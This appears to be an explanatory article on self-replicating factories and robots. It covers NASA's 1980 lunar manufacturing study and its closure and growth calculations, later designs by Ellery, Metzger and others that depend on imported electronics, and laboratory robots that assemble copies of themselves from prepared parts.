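But cells have advantages that an industrial machine would lack. They work in water at mild temperatures, and their raw materials arrive dissolved, so they don't have to crush rock or run a furnace. Their small size also helps them take in food, which has to enter through the surface, because surface area grows more slowly than volume as a cell gets bigger. In Abner and colleagues' model of a cell on minimal medium, the membrane runs out of room for the proteins it needs once the cell has about 37,000 ribosomes, and a bigger cell could not double as fast.

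Organisms also don't produce much of what industry makes, including steel, steady high-power electricity and fast digital computers. According to Ellery, organisms grow materials like wood chemically at a microscopic scale, while engineers process materials with heat and assemble them mechanically at a large scale.

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that biology sets only a lower bound on what is possible. Evolution can reach a design only through small changes, nearly all of which have to be useful on their own. It also works mostly with proteins, and the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in iron or diamond. Stronger materials would have been harder to evolve, because a random change to a tightly bonded structure is less likely to be useful. A competent designer would not face these limits, and human engineers have already outperformed biology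 in many ways.

This reply is less convincing for replication than for strength, because the weakness of those forces has a benefit. It lets proteins fold and ribosomes come together in warm water without anything like an assembly line, which steel parts do not do. Biology shows that fast replication is possible, and engineering shows that strong materials are, but neither shows that one system can have both.

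Organisms might still do some of the manufacturing in an industrial loop. Adamala hopes that biology will eventually replace chemical manufacturing, and Quanta Magazine mentions plastics, fertilizers and drugs as possible products some decades from now. Timber and cotton already come from self-replicating organisms. A loop that used organisms to make its chemicals would need fewer chemical factories, but it would still need mines and furnaces for its metals, and tanks and pumps for the organisms.

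A more speculative idea is to breed large organisms that could build ordinary mines and factories. Humans are a precedent of sorts, since they built all of today's industry starting from stone tools, but it took them a very long time.

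## What did NASA's 1980 study of a self-replicating factory find?

In the summer of 1980, four people working for NASA tried to design a self-replicator made of mining machines, furnaces and robots. They worked it out in enough detail to estimate its weight, its power supply and the amount of soil it would have to dig.

The idea grew out of a 1979 NASA working group that considered making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group calculated that ordinary machinery would need 6,000 years, while machinery that could copy itself would need less than 20. NASA then organized a ten-week summer study of automation at the University of Santa Clara. The study's leaders informally decided to avoid full self-replication because it was controversial, but NASA's head, Robert Frosch, insisted that someone look at it. Four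 participants broke away to form their own team: Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Georg von Tiesenhausen, and Richard Laing, who had devised the self-inspecting machine. The whole summer study, including three other teams on other subjects, took roughly 10,000 hours of work, so the factory design is a rough sketch that a few people made quickly.

The team described two designs. Von Tiesenhausen's factory would build complete copies of itself on neighbouring sites, and might need gigawatts of power. Freitas's factory, which the team called the Lunar Manufacturing Facility (LMF), would grow outwards from a small seed. The team's estimates of weight, power and computing are for the LMF.

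### A factory that unfolds from a lander

The final report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describes a 100-ton seed factory that would land on the Moon, where its robots would spend a year unpacking it into a disc 120 metres across. The factory would then make 100 tons of its own machinery every working year.

The team chose both figures in advance. A hundred tons was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and some of the equipment could not be made much smaller. The smallest practical version of the main chemical plant, for example, weighed about a ton. The team picked one year as a reasonable trial value for the copying time and sized the machinery to meet it, so the copying time is an assumption of the study rather than a finding.

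Five paving robots make the factory floor. Each carries two mirrors 5.4 metres wide, which focus sunlight on levelled soil and melt it into basalt slabs a metre square and 3 centimetres thick. Each slab takes about eight and a half hours, and the floor needs about 10,000 of them.

Two modified front loaders strip-mine soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory. They bring in about 4,000 tons a year, or 40 tons for each ton of new factory, and carry the slag back to fill the pit.

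**Chemical processing.** The study's appendix *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* describes how the factory would separate powdered minerals in a liquid with an electric field, then dissolve them in hydrofluoric acid. The acid turns the silicon and metals into fluorides. Further steps separate the fluorides, and sodium then removes the fluorine from the metals. Hydrogen, needed for water, ammonia and several acids, is the scarcest ingredient. The soil processed in a year contains only about 200 kg of it, and the team's budget allocates all of that, including 5% for spills and other losses. The team admitted that a major leak could put the whole system at risk.

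**Fabrication.** A casting robot shapes plaster moulds and fills them with molten aluminium. It uses tougher moulds for iron and basalt. A laser trims the parts that need a better finish, perhaps a tenth of the total. Aluminium vapour condenses into thin sheets for solar cells. The laser cuts some of these sheets into wire, which the factory insulates with spun basalt thread.

**Assembly.** Robots collect finished parts from a warehouse, fit them together and inspect the result. Mobile robots then carry the new machinery to the edge of the disc, where the factory is growing, or use it for repairs.

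**Computing.** A central computer, partly buried to protect it from radiation, directs the factory. The team estimated that running the factory would take about 16 billion bits and describing it would take 272 billion, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a memory card. The software was a harder problem. Freitas and Gilbreath say that the mining robots' cameras would need artificial intelligence beyond anything available in 1980, because each robot has to navigate a landscape that it keeps digging up.

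**Power.** A canopy of solar cells covers the whole disc, 3 or 4 metres above the floor, and spreads as the factory does.

| Subsystem | Estimated mass in tons |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Assembly, warehouse, transport and repair | 6.1–7.2 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
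| **Total** | **63–146** |

The estimates of power range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal figure of 1.7. The estimates of total mass range from below 100 tons to above it, which the team took as a tentative sign that the design was feasible. They also called the numbers crude, and the ends of the ranges support that. The lowest figure for fabrication, 137 kg, cannot include the equipment for making microchips, which the appendix *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* puts at 7,000 kg on its own. The highest power figure is more than the canopy could realistically supply. The canopy is a disc 120 metres across, which receives about 16 megawatts of sunlight when the Sun is overhead. Getting 1.7 megawatts from that takes solar cells of about 11% efficiency, which is realistic, but 11.5 megawatts would take more than 70%. If the chemical plant needed that much power, the seed would need a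 much larger and heavier canopy.

### Three tests of closure

To decide whether a design like this could really copy itself, the team split closure into three questions:

- *Qualitative closure:* can the system make every kind of thing it consists of?
- *Quantitative closure:* can it make enough of each?
- *Throughput closure:* can it make them fast enough to finish the copy on time?

A design can pass the qualitative test but fail the quantitative one. The lunar factory passes the qualitative test for hydrogen because the soil contains some, but a bad leak would make it fail the quantitative test. A factory that needed traces of gold could in principle dig until it had enough, but this might take centuries longer than the schedule allowed.

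The team proposed applying the three questions to eleven functions in turn, including assembly, mining, transport, repair, computing and power. If the factory cannot make something, or cannot make enough of it, the designer adds machines. If the factory is too slow, the designer changes the machines or allows more time. Any new machine has parts of its own, which may need further machines, so the designer repeats the questions until no gaps remain. In a final round, the designer removes unnecessary equipment. The team thought the procedure would work but found it cumbersome, and they did not complete it for the whole factory. They did quantify one part of the problem, the supply of chemical elements.

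### How much soil does a copy need?

The extraction ratio, R, is the mass of soil that the factory must process to make one kilogram of new factory. Each element has its own ratio. Let O be the element's share of the factory's mass, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction that the chemical plant manages to recover. A kilogram of soil then yields E × I kilograms of the element, so

R = O / (E × I).

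Suppose an element makes up 2% of the factory and 0.1% of the soil, and the plant recovers 93% of it. Then

R = 0.02 / (0.93 × 0.001) ≈ 21.5,

and every kilogram of factory takes 21.5 kg of soil.

If the plant extracts all its elements from the same soil, one after another, the ratio for the whole factory equals the highest ratio for any single element, because enough soil to supply that element also supplies enough of the others. If the plant needed fresh soil for each element, the factory's ratio would be the sum of the individual ratios.

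The team did this calculation for three possible compositions of the factory, using measurements of soil from the dark lunar plains and assuming 93% recovery. The first copied the mix of materials that US industry consumed in the 1970s. The second used "demandite", a hypothetical average of the nonfuel materials Americans consumed in 1968. The third was the team's own estimate for the lunar factory.

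| Composition | Elements | Soil per kg of factory, for full closure | Soil for a 100-ton copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry | 84 | 2,984 kg | 298,400 tons |
| Demandite | 28 | 1,631 kg | 163,100 tons |
| Lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg | 4,500 tons |

All three compositions reach more than 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of factory. When the factory uses the full range of industrial elements, nearly all the digging is therefore needed for the last few per cent of closure.

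This is because closure here is a percentage of mass, and most of the mass of industrial equipment consists of elements common in rock. The soil in the team's data is 13.2% iron, so a factory that was 30% iron would need only about 2.4 kg of soil per kilogram of factory to supply the iron. The same soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper, so a factory that was just 1% copper would need about 750 kg of soil per kilogram of factory to supply the copper. Leaving out the copper would lower closure by one percentage point and greatly reduce the amount of digging.

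Digging more soil also takes more machinery, which the factory must also copy. The team's mining robots weigh 4.4 tons together and are sized to dig 40 kg of soil per kilogram of factory. If each kilogram of factory required 2,984 kg of soil, a fleet that kept to the one-year schedule would weigh about 330 tons, more than three times as much as the seed, and the chemical plant would grow similarly. With only its original robots, the seed would need about 75 years to dig enough soil for one copy. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* gives a copying time of 100 to 1,000 years for a system that extracts all 84 elements.

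The team's most useful step was shortening the list of elements. Their factory has no copper, so its wires are aluminium. They started with the elements needed for structures, ceramics, electronics and magnets, added whatever the chemical plant needed to extract those, then added whatever it needed to make the additions, and continued until the list stopped growing, at 18 elements. This is evidence that closure depends heavily on design, because the requirement differs by a factor of 66 across the three rows of the table even though the raw material is the same.

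The result is less secure than it appears, because the team assumed a 93% recovery rate for every element "for simplicity". That rate would be much harder to achieve for an element present at a few parts per million than for iron. If a plant recovered only a tenth of a rare element, the ratio for that element would be nine times as high. Even under the team's assumptions, the full requirement of 45 kg is slightly more than the 40 kg their robots would deliver.

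Percentages of mass can also make a missing element look unimportant. The factory uses at most 4 kg of boron a year, or 0.004% of its mass, but the team's process for making chips and solar cells depends on it, so a factory with 99.99% closure could still be unable to build its own computer. The team suggested that importing the last 5–10% from Earth, as vitamin parts, might often be cheaper than making it.

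### The parts list

Even with the right elements, a factory must still make parts such as bearings and motors. In a note appended to the report, the engineer W. E. Bradley describes a factory in Muncy, Pennsylvania, that made farm and papermaking machinery. It had a machine shop, a foundry, a woodworking shop and a toolroom that maintained its own lathes and presses. Bradley thought the complex, with the possible exception of the foundry, could duplicate itself with human help. A self-replicating version would also have to make its own power source, buildings, electronics and the robots that replaced the workers. Each of these would require more parts, and more machines to make them.

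The team considered whether such a list ever ends. Suppose that making each kind of part requires, on average, *x* further kinds that are not yet on the list. Those require *x* more each, and so on. Starting from one kind of part, the total is

1 + x + x² + x³ + … = 1 / (1 − x),

provided that *x* is less than 1. If *x* is 1 or more, the list never ends, and closure is impossible.

The total number of kinds of part rises steeply as *x* approaches 1. The final list is ten times as long as the original at 0.9 and a hundred times as long at 0.99. A factory whose basic machines contain 1,000 kinds of part would end up with 10,000 kinds in the first case and 100,000 in the second. The team gave no estimate of *x*.

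In practice *x* should fall as the list grows, because a new machine can use screws, motors and wire that are already on it. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro argued that the list must end because all existing machines together contain a finite number of kinds of part. A finite number of operations can make these parts, and some machines can perform several operations, so a finite set of machines is enough. Like the argument that the world economy already makes all its own machines, this shows that the list is finite but not that it can be short.

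The team estimated the number of parts in its lunar factory from their average mass. Aircraft parts average about 1 kg and car parts about half that. The team assumed 0.1 kg for the factory, which gives a million parts in 100 tons, and guessed that there would be about 1,000 copies of each kind. The casting robot could then work from a library of about 1,000 patterns. To make a million parts in a year, it would have to prepare a mould about every 31 seconds without a break.

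The team counted perhaps 300 basic industrial fabrication techniques and judged that four would probably be enough for a growing seed: plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining. They tested this choice only against a general list of components, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes. The list also includes gaskets, seals and hoses, which usually have to be flexible, and it is hard to see which of the four processes would make them from aluminium, iron or basalt. The four processes were not meant to cover microchips, whose manufacture the team treated separately.

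*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* says that a rigorous demonstration of closure in parts would need an inventory of every screw, washer and spring in the factory, followed by proof that the factory could make each one in the right quantity within a year. The team thought this would take tens of thousands of working hours even for a simple system, more than the entire summer study had. They offered a "plausibility argument" instead, so the study never demonstrated closure in parts.

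### Recomputing the growth

The report says that the lunar factory's output could grow to about a million tons a year "in just 10 years", but recalculation does not support this figure.

Suppose each 100-ton unit takes one working year to build another. Let T be the number of working years since landing, including the year of unpacking, and N the size of the factory measured in seeds. Then

N = 2^(T − 1),

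and the factory makes 100 × N tons a year. After ten working years it has doubled nine times, so N is 512 and the output is 51,200 tons a year.

The report and the paper by Freitas and Zachary both print the formula for output as P = 100 log₂ N, which must be a mistake, because the report's own table of results uses 100 × N. The printed formula would give a factory of 512 units an output of only 900 tons a year, less than two tons per unit.

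The million tons comes from a faster kind of growth, in which all the existing units work together on the next one. Each new unit is then ready sooner and can start helping with the one after it. The report gives the time this takes as

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

After ten working years, N is 12,367 and output is 1.24 million tons a year. But this sum lacks a term. When the unpacking year ends there is only one seed, and it needs a full year to build the second unit, whereas the formula gives it half a year. The correct version is

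T = 1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1)),

which gives about 4,550 units after ten working years and an output of 455,000 tons. The most favourable case is continuous growth, where every new piece of machinery starts contributing the moment it exists. Then N is e^(T − 1), and the output is about 810,000 tons.

| Kind of growth | Tons a year after 10 working years | Working years to reach a million tons a year |
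|---|---|---|
| Each unit builds its own copy | 51,200 | 14.3 |
| All units build the next one, as printed | 1,236,700 | 9.8 |
| All units build the next one, corrected | 455,000 | 10.8 |
| Continuous growth | 810,000 | 10.2 |

Each working year in the report's table also takes two calendar years, presumably because the solar canopy gets no light during the two-week lunar night. Production would therefore reach a million tons a year about 20 to 29 calendar years after landing, based on the corrected calculations.

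The error matters less than the assumptions behind all these figures, which are that copying takes one year, all output goes into growth, and nothing breaks down. If the machinery that makes 100 tons a year weighed 146 tons, as in the team's highest estimate, each copy would take nearly a year and a half. With each unit building its own copy, output after ten working years would then be about 7,000 tons a year instead of 51,200, so a modest error in the seed's weight changes the result by a factor of seven.

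Longer forecasts depend even more on the assumed type of growth. The report says that after 18 years the factory could make more than 4 billion tons a year, roughly the world's industrial output. But its table gives 3.7 billion for the faster kind of growth and 13 million for simple doubling.

### The demonstrations and what became of them

The team wanted NASA to start with a laboratory demonstration before building the factory. They thought the demonstration would take about five years and cost between $5 million and $50 million in 1980 dollars. A robot arm with a computer would take ready-made sections from a parts store and assemble a second robot. It would then copy its software onto a floppy disk, put the disk into the new machine and press the start button. Next, the second robot would have to build a third. The team called this the "fertility test" because it would show that the second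 robot had inherited the ability to reproduce.

The team expected even this to be difficult. Robots of the time were weak for their weight, and people assembled them by hand from parts that a robot could not easily fit together. The team proposed redesigning the robot so that another of the same kind could build it. Bolts would replace glue and welds so that the robots could take each other apart and repeat the demonstration.

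Later stages would gradually remove the help. Robots would assemble their sections from motors, bearings and circuit chips, and then build the machines that make those parts. In von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's version, the system would next work from metal bars and sheets, and finally from ore and soil. The report recommended having a lunar factory operating early in the twenty-first century.

None of this happened. Frosch, the report's main supporter, had said in 1979 that the necessary development might take a decade or so. He left NASA when the presidency changed hands in 1981, before NASA published the report in November 1982, and the new leadership chose not to fund the plan. Freitas and Merkle report that von Tiesenhausen submitted a proposal for a further study of closure, but nothing seems to have come of it. The roboticist Charles Rosen also tried and failed to interest the National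 Science Foundation in self-replicating robots.

The study concluded that a replicating factory was feasible, but this was never put to the practical test the team had designed. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle found only a few later attempts at closure analysis, most of which focused more on whether the right materials were available than on whether there would be enough of them. *Lunar Demandite* (2022), an inventory of lunar materials, lists copper, sodium and the halogens, which include fluorine, as scarce on the Moon. The 1980 design avoids copper, but its chemical plant uses sodium and fluorine. The team calculated that the lunar soil would supply enough of both as long as the plant recycled them.

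## How can a replicating factory obtain the parts that are hardest to make?

NASA's team suggested that a lunar factory could import the last few per cent of its mass. Microchips would be the first parts to import. Freitas and Merkle quote a remark that microchips are at "the top of everyone's list" of vitamin parts (those supplied from outside), because it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of them.

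By one estimate, chipmaking equipment weighs about 35,000 times as much as its product, so a machine making one chip a minute would take 24 days to make its own weight in chips. This assumes rather heavy chips, about an ounce for each ton of machine. A one-ton machine that made a one-gram chip every minute would take almost two years. By comparison, a machine that rolls steel plate produces its own weight in two days, according to *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021).

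The main problem is that a replicating factory needs a whole chip plant to make even a few ounces of chips. Production speed matters less because the factory doesn't need tons of them. Making chips is therefore hardest while the factory is small. The NASA team's 7 tons of chipmaking equipment would be 7% of a 100-ton seed but only 0.007% of a 100,000-ton industry.

A small factory can't simply do without them either, any more than NASA's could do without its few kilograms of boron. In the first set of machines that Metzger and colleagues plan to land on the Moon, electronics make up about 390 kg out of 7.7 tons, or 5%, and nearly every machine contains some. Each excavator has 19 kg of electronics and 70 kg of everything else. With 190 kg of electronics in store, the factory can finish ten more excavators, and a thousand tons of spare iron will not get it an eleventh. If it has a mass M of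 local material and V of imported parts, and each new machine needs m of one and v of the other, the number it can finish is

N = min(M / m, V / v).

When the imported parts run out, V is zero and so is N, however small v may be.

### Importing them

Importing these parts is the easiest strategy to start with. A factory that makes 96% of its own mass needs only a twenty-fifth of the freight required to ship a complete factory. But the imports double each time the factory does, so they total 4 tons for a 100-ton factory and 40,000 tons for a million-ton factory, with half of the 40,000 tons arriving during the last doubling.

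Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one ton near the Moon's poles requires launching about four tons into low Earth orbit. The lowest launch price in 2020 was $1,400 per kilogram, according to Shubov. At that price, the launches needed to land the 4 tons of cargo would cost about $22 million, and those needed to land the 40,000 tons would cost about $220 billion, not including the landers.

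On Earth, shipping something as light as a chip costs little. The main drawback of importing is that the factory depends on its suppliers. It can grow no faster than they can deliver, and they can stop delivering. This dependence might be useful as a safeguard. Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, has designed a lunar replicator that needs salt from Earth for sodium and chlorine. The machine would recycle the salt, but each new copy would need its own supply, so people could stop the replication by withholding it.

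Shubov proposes a "guided self-replicating factory", which relies on human judgement as well as imported parts. The factory would make simple components and get its most complicated machinery from Earth. People would operate it remotely on the Moon, while on Mars or Mercury a crew would live beside it. The crew would have to grow almost as fast as the machinery, reaching tens of thousands of astronauts after 10 to 12 doublings. Shipments from Earth might also increase once exponential growth began. Shubov accepts this dependence on people and shipments because a fully independent factory was beyond the technology of 2021 and might remain so for a very long time.

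*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) proposes partial closure for a much smaller machine, a space probe weighing under 100 kg that would mine asteroids. The probe would print its mechanical parts from "metal clay", a mixture of metal powder and a binder, and carry chips, sensors, radios and solar cells from Earth for its copies. A metal-clay printer weighs about 5 kg and uses 50 watts. A printer that could make electronics or solar cells would weigh more than 100 kg, which is more than the rest of the probe.

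Borgue and Hein estimate that the probe could replicate about 70% of its mass, making 47 kg and bringing 23 kg. This estimate is probably too high because the 47 kg includes all the printing and mining equipment, although the wiring and circuits for that equipment would come from Earth, according to their parts list.

The 47 kg also overstates the saving, because about 45 kg of it is printing and mining equipment that an ordinary probe, weighing about 25 kg, would not need. Each copy therefore saves only about 2 kg of launch mass, while the first probe has to carry 45 kg of extra machinery. Borgue and Hein expect their design to be worthwhile on missions of more than roughly a dozen probes, but it would take about two dozen to make up for the extra mass. The number of copies is also limited by the electronics on board. A mission that launches with electronics for ten copies can make only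 ten, and exponential growth would just use up the supply sooner.

### Designing them out

A designer can also replace a difficult part with one the factory can make, though the replacement is usually worse. Shubov gives the example of a 10-megawatt nuclear power station in space, which would weigh about 11 kg per kilowatt with a turbine and 21 kg with a Stirling engine, a piston engine that is much easier to manufacture. Using the Stirling engine, the factory avoids importing turbines but has to build a station nearly twice as heavy.

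Ellery has taken this approach furthest. Robots, lathes, excavators and 3D printers are all arrangements of electric motors with something to control them, so a factory that could make motors and control circuits from local materials could make most of its other machinery too. A list of materials published in 2017 by Ellery, in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, replaces many of the usual ones with substitutes available on the Moon:

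| Use | Usual material | Lunar substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Copper, aluminium | Nickel, or an iron-nickel-cobalt alloy |
| Motor magnets | Rare-earth permanent magnets | Electromagnets with silicon-steel cores |
| Flexible parts | Rubber | Silicone |
| Lubricants | Hydrocarbon oils | Silicone oils |
| Active electronics | Semiconductor chips | Vacuum tubes of nickel, tungsten, alloy and glass |

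Some of these substitutions greatly reduce performance. Nickel has about four times the electrical resistance of copper, and the alloy nearly thirty times, so a motor wound with either would waste much more power as heat.

Ellery proposes a seed of about 10 tons and estimates that it could copy itself in three to six months. The supporting calculation covers only the energy for refining. Extracting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 350 megajoules, so a one-megawatt supply could produce 10 tons in 40 days. Printing and assembling the parts would take more time.

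In 2017 Ellery expected to have a fully printed motor within months, according to *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*. Eight years later, in *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors*, Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues (2025) described a motor with printed shaft, bearings, bolts, magnets and coils. It turned at about 700 revolutions per minute, but they judged it "too inferior for practical utility".

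The coils were the weak point. A motor's torque is proportional to

n × B × A × i,

where n is the number of turns of wire, B the magnetic field, A the area of the coil and i the current. The group first tried printing coils from plastic filled with copper particles, but these overheated at 3.4 volts, and the motor needed 12. Next they cut ribbons from copper foil. Narrow ribbons broke during winding, so they used ribbons 5 mm wide, which left room for only 17 turns on each pole. An earlier rotor wound with ordinary wire had 95.

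In another test, Ellery and colleagues kept the printed magnets and rotor core but used ordinary wire coils. This motor reached 54% of the speed of the commercial motor they had copied. They suggest adding equipment that draws metal into wire. This seems sensible, but a replicating factory would then have to copy that equipment too.

The experiment shows that every part of a working motor can be printed, but the result is still some way from a motor that a lunar factory could make. Making the motor took three printing methods and careful assembly by hand. It also took copper, rare-earth magnets and a plant-based plastic, all of which have substitutes on the lunar list.

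**The electronics.** Vacuum tubes are much easier to make than chips, but a computer needs many of them. Simple logic operations take one or two tubes each. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes and weighed nearly three times as much as Ellery's seed. Memory is just as difficult. Ellery suggests magnetic cores, which store each bit in a small magnetic ring. If each ring weighed a milligram, the 16 billion bits that NASA's team allowed for running its factory would need 16 tons of rings.

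Ellery hopes to avoid a conventional computer by using analogue neural networks, circuits in which each artificial neuron is a piece of hardware. A circuit with two such neurons has steered a small rover around obstacles on a desktop. Planning the work of a factory is a much bigger task, and nobody knows how many neurons it would take. As a compromise, the factory could control its motors with vacuum tubes and import a few chips for planning. This would greatly reduce the weight of imports, but the factory would still need those chips to keep growing.

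In 2017 Ellery had not yet printed any electronics and estimated that a working prototype, similar to a desktop 3D printer that could copy itself, was six years away. In 2025 the group listed sensors and computing electronics among the remaining work. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) still calls self-replication a near-term capability, but the slow progress on motors is a reason to doubt that, especially since Ellery expected the electronics to take longer.

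### Growing towards closure

Metzger and colleagues would import chips at first and learn to make them later. Operators on Earth would use the first machines, which cannot copy themselves, to build a second generation out of poor-quality alloys. This second generation would be heavier and less efficient than the first, but each later one would make better materials and more of its own electronics. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting again with the machines of the 1700s and working back up to the present, except that people already know how everything works.

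| Generation | Weight compared with Earth-built equivalents | Electronics made on the Moon | New products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | None | Crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells |
| 2 | 2.5 times | A few simple components | Plastics, rubber |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 90% | Circuit boards |
| 4 | Same | 95% | Machines for making chips |
| 5 | Same | 99% | Chips |
| 6 | Same | 100% | Everything it needs |

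In the version that needs the least cargo, 12 tons of equipment land on the Moon over about 20 years and grow into 156 tons of machinery with 60 humanoid robots. In a faster version, 41 tons grow into 40,000 tons with as many as 100,000 robots. The faster version needs more from Earth because it builds more machines before it can make their electronics. The slower version runs production at half speed, keeping the industry at around 100 tons until it no longer needs imports. This saves 29 tons of cargo, but the industry ends up less than 1/200 the size, which is estimated to set it back about eight years.

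Importing electronics forever would take far more cargo: at 5% of the machinery's weight, about 2,000 tons for an industry of 40,000 tons.

The results depend heavily on a few assumptions:

- *Printing speed.* The main version assumes that each printer produces half a kilogram of parts an hour. Commercial printers at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15 kg, and at that speed one generation could take ten years to build the next. The authors suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in them, which should be much faster.
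- *Sunlight.* They assume solar power for 70% of the time, which is possible only at favourable sites near the poles. At 40%, the final industry is less than a tenth of the size.
- *Robot speed.* If robots take three times as long to assemble each machine, the cargo rises from 41 tons to about 83, unless the builders accept a delay of six to eight years.

The model's most important assumption is about chips. The authors chose the percentages of electronics in the table as targets, without working out what equipment would achieve them. They modeled later generations as scaled versions of the first, which has no chip plant, and set aside 80 tons of construction equipment and 10 tons of metal for building dust-free laboratories. They argue that, within a couple of decades, robots will build chipmaking machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. But people on Earth rely on a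 large network of suppliers for the lenses, lasers, pumps and very pure materials, and the lunar industry would need one too. So the model gives a good reason to delay growth until a factory can make its own chips, but very little evidence about how small such a factory could be.

Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, calls the modelling "simplistic" and says it was meant to encourage a larger study, which nobody had yet funded. Metzger very roughly estimates, from the International Space Station's cost per ton, that the project would cost $17 billion to $60 billion. Metzger also warns that the model could prove far too simple if hardware broke down with nobody there to repair it, and therefore assumes that the work would take place beside a crewed lunar outpost.

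## How far have real machines gone in copying themselves?

Nobody has built any of these lunar factories. People have been building machines that copy themselves since the 1950s, but all of them made their copies from something much closer to a finished machine than rock is.

### Assembling a copy from finished pieces

The simplest self-copying machines are wooden blocks. In 1957 Lionel Penrose, a geneticist, and his son Roger, a mathematician, described two kinds with interlocking edges. Shaking the surface under loose blocks knocks them together but does not hook them. If a pair that is already hooked is added, its tilt makes neighbouring blocks hook together in the same order, and the pairs multiply. In *RepRap*, Jones, Haufe and colleagues count this among the most elegant work in the field. The blocks have no motor or program, so the shaking supplies all the energy, and a new pair inherits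 only the order of its two blocks. *Machines making other machines* (2005) describes later work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on the same problem of replicating from components that turn up at random.

Gregory Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University built robots that fetch the pieces themselves. Freitas and Merkle report that in a one-semester course in 2002, eight teams of students designed self-replicating robots that people drove by remote control. A year later, in *An autonomous self-replicating robotic system*, Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian (2003) described what they believed was the first fully autonomous self-replicating robot. It had four pieces: a controller, a left tread, a right tread, and a gripper with sensors. Using three assembly stations, it assembled a copy in 135 seconds. Jones and colleagues call it only "semi-autonomous". Nobody steered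 it, but people had built the stations and the pieces, and a complete motorized tread is already a large part of a robot.

A claim of self-replication is stronger when the machine starts from simpler pieces, because more of the work then happens during the copying. *Robotic self-replication* (Lee and Chirikjian, 2007) describes a robot that assembled its copy from six simpler subsystems. Matt Moses had gone further in 2002 with a machine made of sixteen types of snap-together parts. Given enough parts, it could build most of a copy, but its frame was too flexible for it to finish without help. A machine made of simple parts needs many accurate joints, and it may not be stiff enough to make more of them.

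Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams worked with Hod Lipson at Cornell University to build a robot that avoids this problem by using very capable parts (*Self-reproducing machines*, 2005). The robot is a stack of four cubes, each about 10 cm wide. Every cube has electromagnets on its faces, a motor that swivels its two halves, and the complete program for replication. According to Cornell's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), the stack bends over and sets its top cube on the table, then collects more cubes from two feeding points and adds them to the new stack. One robot cannot reach over another of the same height, so the copy helps to finish itself. The process takes about two and a half minutes. People only have to restock the feeding points, and the table supplies the power. The robot does nothing useful besides copying itself. Lipson, like NASA's team, regards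 self-replication as a matter of degree.

Lipson's group, now at Columbia University, has since worked on robots that pick up parts in less orderly surroundings. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes bars 28 cm long that can stretch by half and have magnets at both ends. Six bars formed a triangle and a star, which merged and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar as a walking stick and moved down a slope at least 66% faster. An operator controlled the bars from a keyboard, and the folding worked best when the robot crawled off a ledge against an obstacle placed there for the purpose. One robot also helped another form, but the experiment was mainly about growth.

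*Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes modular robots that made copies of themselves. Each module has its own battery, computer and two motors. A "seal" of five modules docked with five loose ones, which folded into a second seal while still attached. The two robots then pulled apart, and the new one made several turns. A three-module "trilobite" did the same, and each robot made only one copy.

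In one respect the 2026 Columbia robots needed more help than the 2005 Cornell robot, because a person had to find each module, steer the parent to it and judge by eye whether it had docked. The Cornell robot's next cube was always in the same place, while the Columbia modules lay scattered, which made them harder to find. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether a copy can make another copy, which NASA's team called the fertility test.

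### Robots that build with blocks

A group at MIT has a practical reason to want robots that copy themselves. Suppose a robot has to build a cube 2ᴺ blocks wide. It must place 2³ᴺ blocks, and its average trip grows in proportion to 2ᴺ, so the total time grows as

2³ᴺ × 2ᴺ = 2⁴ᴺ.

If the robot first makes 2ᴺ robots like itself, they can share the work, and the build time grows only as 2³ᴺ. For a cube 64 blocks wide, 64 robots would take roughly a 64th of the time one robot would need. Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues calculate in *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (2022) that adding larger robots, which carry many blocks at once, reduces the growth to 2²ᴺ.

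The paper's robots copied themselves only in simulation, despite its title. The real hardware used bought servo motors and circuit boards, and the magnets that joined its modules were too weak for one robot to build another. Neil Gershenfeld, who leads the group, told MIT News that a fully autonomous self-replicating system was still years away.

In 2024 the group replaced the magnets with solder. *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* (Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld) describes a robot made of two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. It stacked eight more modules of the same types into a second robot, and a heater melted the solder at each joint. Each joint took about six minutes to melt and cool, so the seven joints between modules took about 42 minutes. A person handed the robot each module and wired power to the new machine after the first module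 was in place. The two robots then worked together on a small beam that could carry one of them.

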